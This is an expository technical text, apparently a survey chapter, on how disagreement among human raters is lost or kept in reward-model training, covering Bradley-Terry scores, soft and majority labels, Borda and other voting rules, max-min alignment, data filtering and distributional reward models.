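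Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four categories. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference. A constructed preference is formed on the spot and can change with the wording or the context. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a rater misunderstanding the question. A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across equivalent wordings. They recommend leaving out or downweighting non-attitudes and improving the task where artifacts are common. Methods for representing different values would then apply only to genuine preferences.

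Their first test uses PRISM. They found 683 cases in which one participant had rated two very similar responses to very similar prompts. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 cases, and in 44 of those 136 the texts were identical. One participant rated the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as genuine.

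These shares do not estimate how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. Their classification also depended on the content. They counted inconsistent ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. But in PRISM, a participant's first message brought up to four responses, so the ratings may instead have differed because the greeting appeared beside better alternatives on one occasion and worse ones on another.

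The second test uses PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. On pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a more technically worded version. That person may have had a firm view about sabotage but failed to recognise it in the second request.

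Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the more consistent half of the raters judged prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They argue that ordinary models of random error can't easily account for this. But random answers could have the same effect if most of the prompts deserve high ratings, because errors near the top of the scale can lower a rating much more than they can raise it.

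They argue that inattention does not account for the inconsistencies, which persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with wording and content. They also argue that averaging many judgments would not remove systematic errors. They accept that a more detailed statistical model could give each rater and each item its own error rate, but maintain that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on context. They do not dismiss every unstable choice, and regard choosing A over B in 75% of contexts as a weak preference that can be worth training on.

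Another objection is that both tests use 100-point ratings, while reward models usually learn from comparisons. A person can place the slider 20 points lower on another day and still rank the same response first. PRISM's participants never saw the slider's number, so they could not deliberately repeat it. Comparisons avoid this problem, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are more direct evidence. They fit the claim that slight preferences are unreliable, but also show some stability in strong ones.

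Ghafouri and colleagues say they do not know how common the problem is in other datasets, or whether removing inconsistent answers would produce better reward models.

### What is different about text

Clip raters were not perfectly consistent either. Christiano and colleagues suspected that inconsistency between contractors was one reason why human labels sometimes did worse than labels from a program. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which implies a wrong choice in 5% of pairs where one clip is plainly better. Two such raters would agree on about 90% of those pairs. Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed on 72% of summary pairs, but many of those pairs were close, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder text is to judge.

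Some causes of disagreement barely arise with short clips of equal length, which a rater can watch in full. The instructions for comparing the clips also gave a single goal, such as moving to the right. A written response to an open-ended request can be accurate but incomplete, or helpful to an expert and useless to a beginner. Its reader may also have a purpose the prompt doesn't mention.

In most of the clip experiments, researchers could check a rater's choice against the game score or the simulator's reward. Summaries and advice have no such score. Stiennon and colleagues checked raters' choices against their own, although two of the researchers chose different summaries in about a quarter of comparisons.

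## What a single score does with disagreement

A reward model gives each response one score, whatever the reason its raters disagreed. Disagreement can only affect the size of the gap between two scores. If a share $q$ of raters choose A over B, and $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

$$-\left[q\log\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\right].$$

If a fraction $q$ of raters prefer the first of two texts, the average training loss on that pair is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = q$, where $\Delta$ is the first text's score minus the second's. The best gap is therefore $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 0.41 for a 60–40 vote and 0 for an even vote.

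An even vote between two responses can mean that all the raters find them equally good and pick at random, or that half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single comparison from each rater cannot distinguish these cases. A response that divides people can therefore get the same score as one that everyone considers equal to the alternative.

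### One label, a majority or a soft label

Developers can record disagreement among raters in several ways. Suppose 60% of a large pool of raters would choose text A in each of many similar pairs.

| Label on each pair | How often A wins in the labels | Best gap |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's choice | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority of three raters | 64.8% | 0.61 |
| Majority of five raters | 68.3% | 0.77 |
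| Majority of the whole pool | 100% | No finite value |
| Soft label | Every pair counts 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B | 0.41 |

With one label per pair, the network is trained on a definite winner and can learn how raters split only from similar pairs. A soft label records the split on the pair itself, as the share of raters who preferred each text. Both kinds of label lead to the same best gap between the two texts' scores, but soft labels do so with less random variation. However, they require several raters per pair and still don't show whether those raters were indifferent or divided.

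Majority labels exaggerate the gap, and adding raters widens it even when nobody's preferences change. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers use majority labels deliberately, treating minority votes as noise. This makes sense if those votes are mistakes, but if they reflect differences in taste, majority labels remove those differences from the data.

### One length for everyone

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short response to a long one by 1 unit of benefit, and 40% prefer the long one by 3 units. If a unit is the same amount of benefit for every rater, the long response is better on average by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units.

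If everyone votes consistently, the short response wins 60% of the votes and scores 0.41 higher. This gap doesn't depend on how strongly the minority prefers the long response, so it would be the same if the minority preferred it by 30 units.

Now suppose that each person votes with Bradley-Terry noise. The share of votes for the short response is

$$0.6\,\sigma(1) + 0.4\,\sigma(-3) = 0.6 \times 0.731 + 0.4 \times 0.047 \approx 0.458,$$

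and the long response's score is higher by 0.17. People with the milder preference vote against it 27% of the time and people with the stronger one only 5% of the time, so the votes contain some information about strength. But the gap is still much smaller than the average benefit of 0.6. Even a minority preference of 30 units would raise it only to 0.25.

Policy training can turn either gap into a strong tendency to write one of the responses. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that initially wrote both responses equally often would write the short one 98% of the time after consistent votes, or the long one 85% of the time after noisy votes. In the first case, 40% of readers would almost always get the response they like less. Unless the prompt indicates what the reader wants, the policy can't adjust the length to suit different readers.

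If the reward model extends the preference to every difference in length, the preference can also affect other prompts. The model then penalizes detail in general, even though raters were split over how much detail to give.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

With more than two responses, the pooled votes produce a ranking that matches a known voting rule, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved. They study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which criterion the rater applied. The ranking follows the Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting reformer, which is a response's average rate of winning against the alternatives:

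$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} P(a \succ c).$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses, and a response counts as tying with itself. The theorem is that $a$ gets a higher fitted score than $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count. It assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set, and a model that can give each response any score. A small penalty on large scores ensures that a best fit exists even if one response always wins.

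The proof starts from the fact that at the lowest loss, changing any one score slightly brings no improvement. Leaving out the small penalty, this gives

$$\sum_{c} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c} P(a \succ c).$$

The fitted scores therefore reproduce each response's overall win rate, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular alternative. The left side increases with $r_a$ when the values of $r_c$ are fixed, so a response with a higher overall win rate must have a higher score.

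Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the result differs from both the average benefit and the majority's choice. The last row below shows the scores that minimise the loss, with C's score set to zero.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Benefit to 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Benefit to 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average benefit | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
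| Average win rate against the other two | 60% | 65% | 25% |
| Fitted score | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

A has by far the highest average benefit, and 60% of raters prefer it to each alternative. The reward model still gives B the highest score because raters prefer B to C 90% of the time. It predicts that raters will choose B over A in 54% of comparisons, although they do so in only 40%. If C were left out of the comparisons, A would get the highest score.

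The number of raters behind each label can also change the winner. If every label records the majority of the whole pool, A wins both its contests and comes first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. If each label records the majority of three randomly chosen raters, B stays ahead, with an average win rate of 66.2% to A's 64.8%. With five raters, A leads by 68.3% to 65.4%.

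Pooled comparisons rank responses by average benefit under one further condition: raters' departures from the average must be independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each. This is plausible when the departures come from careless clicks, but not when they come from differences in taste, because some responses divide people more than others.

No method can always recover the average benefit of a response from comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an example of two responses. The first is worth 0 to everyone, and the second is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half. Raters split evenly between the two, although the second is better by 1 on average. If the second is instead worth 1 to half the raters and −3 to the other half, they still split evenly, but it is worse by 1 on average.

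An imaginary chatbot for college applicants illustrates the danger of reducing disagreement to a single score. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but may leave a few without the information they need to afford college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Bai and colleagues' comparisons, in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. To make the criterion harder to infer, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response. The reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response above the safe one in 52% of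 cases, compared with 4% for the one trained only on harmlessness and 25% for the one trained on both. Hidden context may do less harm in the original data, where the type of prompt often revealed which criterion applied.

A real reward model cannot set each score independently, because all its scores depend on the same network weights. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that, when the score is a linear function of fixed features, this constraint can make the fitted model rank one response below another even though every rater prefers the first. The proof does not establish how common this is.

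### Reward models on pairs that divided raters

According to the formula, a split vote should produce a small gap between the two responses' scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets they had used to catalogue the causes of disagreement. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using either majority labels or every rater's label, and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. They also tested two large existing reward models on MultiPref.

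The detection score in the table measures how well a small gap identifies pairs on which raters had strong, opposite preferences. A score of 1 would mean that every such pair had a smaller gap than every pair on which raters agreed, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Accuracy is the share of individual raters' choices that the model predicted.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
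|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | 0.49 | | |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 63.8% | 0.40 | | |

All the detection scores are below chance, some only slightly, so the reward gaps were no smaller on pairs that divided raters than on pairs they agreed on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that policy training rewards a decisive choice equally whether or not raters agree.

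Using all the labels made the models less confident in general. On MultiPref, the average probability they gave to their preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 when raters agreed on a winner, and from 0.66 to 0.58 when most raters called a tie. But this did not help identify the pairs that divided raters.

The formula describes a model that can fit each pair separately, so the results do not contradict it. A real network has to predict from the text whether a new pair will divide people. It may instead apply a general pattern, such as scoring longer responses higher, and be most confident where lengths differ most. Length was also the most common cause of disagreement in these datasets. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether this explains the results. Reward models that output a distribution of scores did detect divided pairs better than chance.

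### AI judges on the same pairs

Zhang and colleagues also asked an AI judge to compare the responses, using instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark that allow a tie. The table shows how often the judge picked a winner.

| Raters' verdict | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Preferred different responses | 73.8% | 57.3% |
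| Strongly preferred different responses | 76.0% | 65.0% |

When raters had strong, opposite preferences between two responses, the judge named a winner at least as often as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call these pairs ties. But a judge meant to predict the majority should name a winner when three of four raters prefer one response.

On divided pairs where one response complied with a possibly harmful request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses refused, it favoured refusals that suggested a solution or encouraged the user to seek professional help over those that only said the model could not comply. On ambiguous requests, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked the user what they meant.

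A developer who has trained a model to refuse, or to ask when a request is unclear, would therefore lose points for a policy that many raters support. The lower scores for asking may be partly fair, since the user has to spend another turn answering. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts that their own model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. In 21 of them the responses differed over whether to comply, and WildBench's judge preferred compliance every time. Zhang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks of general ability leave out prompts that divide people.

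### More than one acceptable response

A forced choice always produces a winner, even when a rater would have accepted either response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice and recruited people in Malaysia, where the answer to a simple question can depend on a person's region or history. For example, the country's independence can mean the independence of the Federation of Malaya in 1957 or the formation of Malaysia, with Sabah and Sarawak, in 1963.

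The final data cover 20 participants and 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three participants each saw three responses written by different language models, marked each one acceptable or not, and gave a short reason. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, and accepted more than one response to the same prompt 70% of the time.

On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had the support of two or more participants. Keeping only the response with the most support would discard the others. In one case, all three participants accepted practical advice about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

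If every participant had accepted responses at random at the overall rate of 65%, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The observed 79% therefore follows from how readily people accepted responses, and does not show that they shared a coherent second point of view. The written reasons are better evidence of a shared view, but Chua and colleagues present only selected examples.

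They also report that responses in position A were the single winner on 57 prompts, compared with 36 for B and 14 for C, although similar numbers of responses in each position had majority support (79, 80 and 73). But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so the rule for breaking ties may explain part of A's lead.

The study by Chua and colleagues supports the point that a record of one chosen response leaves out whether the other was also acceptable. They did not train a reward model, though, and a Bradley-Terry model would not discard the second-best response as their single-winner rule does. It scores every response and could give two widely accepted ones similar scores. The second-best response could still be lost later, if policy training concentrated on the one with the slightly higher score.

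### The case for pooling votes

Pooling judgments works well when people are answering the same question and make independent mistakes. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, the majority view of three raters matched the researchers' judgments more often than a single rater's did. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) also cites research on voting about facts, which suggests that input from many people makes judgments more accurate.

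One argument for the Borda count, even when people's values differ, is that it favours responses most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if it meant catering to the most extreme people. Halpern and colleagues give the classic objection that favouring widely acceptable responses means rewarding bland ones over distinctive ones.

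Asking people how strongly they feel also lets them exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two raters give a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. By reporting 0, the third rater lowers the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to 3. Using the median instead of the average removes this incentive. The Borda count also gives raters reasons to misreport their preferences. Misreporting is a bigger concern with users who want to influence a product than with paid raters who never see the trained policy.

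Halpern and colleagues report limits that Gölz and colleagues proved on how much average benefit pooling can lose. The limits assume that benefits lie between 0 and 1 and that raters vote with Bradley-Terry noise, where $\eta$ measures how consistently they follow their preferences. For large $\eta$, the best response's average benefit can be about $\eta$ times the Borda winner's in bad cases, and the ratio never exceeds a constant multiple of $\eta^2$. No rule that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a ratio much below $\eta/2$. The worst case gets worse as raters become more consistent, as in the example about length, where consistent votes did not show how strongly the minority felt.

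### The choice of a rule

Researchers in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, object that pooling is not neutral. Conitzer and colleagues show this with an example in which 23 voters rank three options.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

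The same votes produce a different winner under each of three rules. Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Under instant runoff, C has the fewest first places and drops out, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Majorities also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Ranked pairs breaks this cycle by discarding the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins.

A better formula cannot remove the choice altogether. Arrow's 1951 theorem applies to rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Suppose such a rule must rank A above B whenever everyone prefers A to B, and the order of A and B must not depend on how people rank other options. The theorem shows that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets both conditions. The Borda count breaks the second, which is why removing C changed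 the winner in the earlier example.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should decide openly whose preferences count and how to combine them, because improvised methods may marginalise some groups. Halpern and colleagues argue that treating reward modelling as mere estimation hides a choice between values. On this view, developers who use the default loss are making a moral decision, even if they don't mean to.

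The argument does not establish which rule to use, and some ideals of democratic voting may not suit the task. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether experienced raters should have more weight. Voting rules also take preferences as given, so they cannot correct for raters who misread a response or had no real preference.

### An impossibility result

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim, that a single reward cannot align a policy with diverse preferences. They divide raters into groups, each with its own reward function. Fitting one reward model to the pooled comparisons averages the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. If $\phi^*$ stands for the pooled model's parameters and $\phi_u^*$ for those that fit group $u$, then

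$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share, $D$ limits the size of the features that describe a response, and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With two groups and one comparison, $\epsilon$ is the difference between their probabilities of choosing the same response. If 90% of the majority and 20% of the minority choose the short response, $\epsilon$ is 0.7. For a minority that supplies a fifth of the data, the mismatch is at least 0.14/$D$, four times the minimum for the majority. Chakraborty and colleagues then derive a lower bound on how far the trained policy falls short of one tailored to the group.

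The result assumes fixed groups that each follow the Bradley-Terry model, a reward that is linear in known features, and unlimited data. With more than two groups, it applies only to a group distinctive enough to make $\epsilon$ positive. Its standard is also high, because no single policy can be best for two groups that want different things. The theorem therefore measures the loss from serving everyone with one reward, but does not show that choosing a single policy differently would avoid that loss.

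Their first experiment shows that training can fail a minority even when its preferences don't directly conflict with the majority's. They trained GPT-2 to write film reviews from comparisons in which 80% of simulated raters preferred positive reviews and ignored length, while 20% preferred short reviews and ignored sentiment. A short, positive review would have pleased both groups, but the policy wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. When two reviews have equal sentiment, the shorter one should win 60% of votes, which the formula converts to a reward gap of 0.41. When they have equal length, the more positive one should win 90%, a gap of 2.20. The votes therefore rewarded brevity much less than positive sentiment, which may explain why the reviews were too long for the minority.

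In a second experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was twice as large, the figures were 73% and 49%. When it was ten times as large, they were 72% and 42%, so the model did worse than guessing for the smaller group.

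Chakraborty and colleagues propose to train the policy for whichever group currently benefits least. This max-min rule protects a minority that an average would ignore, but adopting it is a choice between values. *MPO* (2025) describes it as giving priority to the worst-performing reward. The rule also requires a common scale for the groups' benefits. In the earlier example, the majority preferred the short response by 1 unit and the minority preferred the long one by 3. If the short response counts as zero for both groups, choosing the long one leaves the majority at −1, so the rule picks the short one. If each group's favourite counts as zero, the short response leaves the minority at −3 and the long one leaves the majority at −1, so the rule picks the long one. The groups' comparisons are the same in both cases, so they do not determine where zero should be.

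## Reward models and data that keep disagreement visible

A developer can see how raters split on a particular pair only if the dataset records the split. MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 do this by including several raters' judgments of the same responses.

### Several raters and separate questions

HelpSteer2's raters also score five qualities separately: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. When two raters prefer different summaries, separate scores can show that they agree on accuracy and coverage but weight them differently, which their choices alone would not show. The developer can then choose the weights openly.

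People seem able to judge different qualities of a response separately. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had participants rate responses on five dimensions. Of the responses they rated as emotionally aware, participants also rated 20.8% as toxic and 33.5% as stereotypically biased.

Clearer instructions can remove disagreement caused by an unclear task. If a prompt doesn't indicate how much detail the user wants, a developer can tell raters to assume a short answer is enough. The raters will then agree more often, but users who send such prompts will still want answers of different lengths. The data will reflect the developer's choice and no longer show that users' preferences vary.

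Several raters per pair also cost money that could buy labels for more prompts. Suppose a budget covers 12,000 judgments, enough for one label on 12,000 pairs or three labels on 4,000. Stiennon and colleagues' agreement rate implies that a rater gives the commoner answer about 83% of the time and a majority of three gives it about 92% of the time. To detect a faint pattern in the labels, what counts is the gap between commoner and rarer answers, which is 0.66 for single labels and 0.84 for majorities. The number of labels needed falls with the square of this gap, so a rough measure of the information in each dataset is

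$$12{,}000 \times 0.66^2 \approx 5{,}200 \quad\text{and}\quad 4{,}000 \times 0.84^2 \approx 2{,}800.$$

By this measure, single labels are nearly twice as informative. Training on all three votes instead of their majority recovers some of the loss but still covers only a third as many pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that reward models got worse without the low-confidence labels, which fits this calculation because even a doubtful label on a new pair adds some information.

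The calculation assumes that there is a right answer and that raters miss it at random. To learn which pairs divide people, a developer needs repeated labels on the same pairs, not more prompts. As a compromise, Stiennon and colleagues drew a small part of each rater's questions from a shared pool, which let them measure disagreement without paying for repeated labels on every pair.

### Filtering and relabelling

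Another response is to clean up existing labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and selected 26 million to train a series of Bradley-Terry reward models.

In the first stage, a language model describes each pair, including the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and which qualities a user would want. It also writes a guideline for judging that pair. Human raters check a set of pairs against these guidelines. They may use a search engine or other language models, and have a model run any code, but must make the final decision themselves.

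The researchers then train a reward model on labels from AI judges and test it on the human labels. When it gets a pair wrong, they fetch up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. The more confident it was in a correct answer, the fewer they fetch. The AI judges then label the new pairs, using prompts that include similar human-labelled examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

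The second stage uses no human raters. A pair can stay without further labelling if the reward model scores its recorded winner higher. Otherwise, AI judges decide. Another filter checks the recorded labels against a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs.

The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The smaller model also depended less on style. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better response despite differences in style, it was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the larger model. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs, by contrast, did not improve the model the researchers started with.

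Human work accounted for much of the improvement. In a test of the first round, filtering with AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and filtering with human raters raised it by 2.3. In a second test, the raters' labels added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 when they also saw the description, and 3.2 when they could also use outside tools.

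The same filter can also erase differences in taste from the data. Suppose raters compared a short and a long answer on 100 similar pairs and preferred the short one 60 times. A reward model trained on these pairs scores the short answers higher, so the filter keeps those 60 pairs and sends the other 40 to the AI judges. If the judges also prefer the short answers and the filter drops the 40 pairs, the remaining data are unanimous. The best-fitting gap between the two scores was 0.41 before filtering and has no upper limit afterwards.

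For an experimental model, Liu and colleagues also swapped the winner and loser in some of the discarded pairs, which raised the benchmark average to 88.6. Swapping corrects the data when a wrong sum was labeled the winner. In the example about length, though, it would turn 40 votes for the long answer into 40 votes against it.

Liu and colleagues caution that a single reward model may not capture conflicting preferences, and that strict guidelines may miss minority preferences. They also say that not all the discarded pairs were wrong or useless, and that a limited budget kept them from checking the swapped ones closely.

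Most of the benchmarks would not reveal the loss, because they count only one response as correct. The Ties category of RewardBench 2 is an exception, because its questions have several correct answers. A good reward model should score the correct answers close together and well above the wrong ones. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 84.1% on RewardBench 2, higher than any earlier model in the comparison, but scored 81.2% on Ties, where the best earlier model reached 90.6%. The Ties questions are factual, so they test only part of the problem.

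### A mean and a variance for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues put the disagreement into the score. Their reward models output a distribution of scores for each response, meant to cover the values that different raters or different criteria would give it. In the simpler version, the distribution is normal, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that a rater chooses A over B is the chance that a draw from A's distribution exceeds a draw from B's:

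$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the response that the rater chose.

Suppose A's score has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and B's score has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2. The formula gives B a 54% chance of being chosen. A Bradley-Terry model could make the same prediction with a score gap of 0.16, but it would not show that B's score varies far more.

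The spread also gives a measure of how much disagreement a dataset contains. Siththaranjan and colleagues define

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)}{\operatorname{Var}(\mu) + \operatorname{E}[\sigma^2]},$$

which is the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain. They tested it on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without telling the model which criterion applied to which pair. The categorical version in the table gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores instead of assuming a normal distribution.

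| Training data | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, $r^2$ was lowest when the criteria were mixed. But an $r^2$ of 0.53 corresponded to mixed criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other, so a developer needs a comparison value to tell from $r^2$ whether a dataset mixes criteria.

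The researchers also used the spread to resist jailbreaks. A harmful response to a jailbreak is often also helpful, so its distribution should be wide. They scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which for a normal distribution is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$. In the example above, A then scores −0.2 and B scores −3.5, although B has the higher mean.

| Reward model, trained on both criteria | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
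|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributions alone made the problem slightly worse. The improvement came from the cautious scoring rule, which reduced accuracy on helpfulness by at most 2 points.

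That rule penalises any response that divides raters, whatever the reason. If raters are split over whether to refuse a request, both refusing and complying are marked down. A detailed answer that some people love and others find tedious would score lower than a dull one that everybody finds passable. For jailbreaks, the lowest opinion of a response is a sensible guide, but a developer cannot tell from the distribution when to rely on it.

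The raters in this test also had different instructions, which made their criteria unusually distinct. Zhang and colleagues' results on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 reflect ordinary disagreement more closely. On those datasets, models that output distributions did better than chance at detecting pairs on which raters disagreed.

### Why comparisons leave the spread undetermined

If every mean and standard deviation doubles, the numerator and denominator of the choice formula also double, so the predicted choices stay the same. Comparisons therefore can't determine the scale of the means or the standard deviations, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves.

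A single factor applied to all responses would do little harm, because it cancels out of $r^2$ and doesn't change which response has the best bottom 1%. But raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so the factor can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted choice. A developer who looks for the prompts with the widest distributions might therefore find prompts that training happened to give a larger factor.

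The proposed remedy is to add two labels per response, called anchors, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. Together they sort responses into something like bad, normal and good. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points at which the cumulative normal distribution equals them, then

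$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1.$$

With thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that exceeds the lower threshold 90% of the time and the higher one 40% of the time has $z_1 = 1.28$ and $z_2 = -0.25$. Only a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 1.30 fit these values.

Multi-rater datasets seldom contain such labels, so the researchers took them from Skywork's reward model or from DeepSeek's language models acting as judges. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on about 20,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, with soft labels except where noted. RewardBench has fixed correct answers, while PPE-P measures agreement with human preferences.

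| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.7% | 63.0% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.9% | 61.4% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Predicting a variance without anchors brought no benefit over the Bradley-Terry model. Adding anchors raised accuracy, though less on human preferences than on RewardBench. When the researchers trained on MultiPref instead, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised RewardBench accuracy from 71.7% to 80.4% but lowered PPE-P accuracy from 59.3% to 58.2%.

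Part of the gain may come from the content of the anchors, which give the new reward model a strong AI system's assessment of each response. The other models in the table lack these assessments, so a fairer comparison would give them to a Bradley-Terry model in some other form. The anchors also come from one judge at a time, so they contain no information about how people differ. They set the scale for the model's estimates of disagreement, but the information about disagreement comes only from the raters' split votes in the training data.

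The researchers also trained a small policy with PPO and judged its responses with a larger reward model. Policies trained against the anchored models did not deteriorate during training, while those trained against the plain mean-and-variance model and the majority-label model soon got worse. Choosing among sampled responses by a lower part of the reward distribution gave better results. These tests measure agreement with one AI system's standard, not whether the policy served people with different tastes.

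### Scores as probabilities over quality levels

A normal distribution has one peak, so it describes a response that half the raters love and half hate as one with a middling mean and a large variance. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lets the distribution take other shapes. A language model reads a response and gives a probability to each level on a rating scale. If $p_A(i)$ is the probability that response A belongs at level $i$, then

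$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_i p_A(i) \sum_{j<i} p_B(j).$$

This adds up the cases in which A's level is higher than B's. It counts a tie as zero for both sides, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues' categorical model counts it as half a win for each.

Suppose response A divides people, with a 50% chance of being at level 1 on a five-level scale and a 50% chance of being at level 5, while response B is acceptable to everyone and always at level 3. The formula correctly gives an even split, but it gives the same split if B is the divisive response and A is always at level 3. Comparisons with a third response could show which one is divisive. A response at level 4, for example, would beat the acceptable one every time and the divisive one half the time. With only one pair of responses per prompt, the model has to estimate which is divisive from similar texts.

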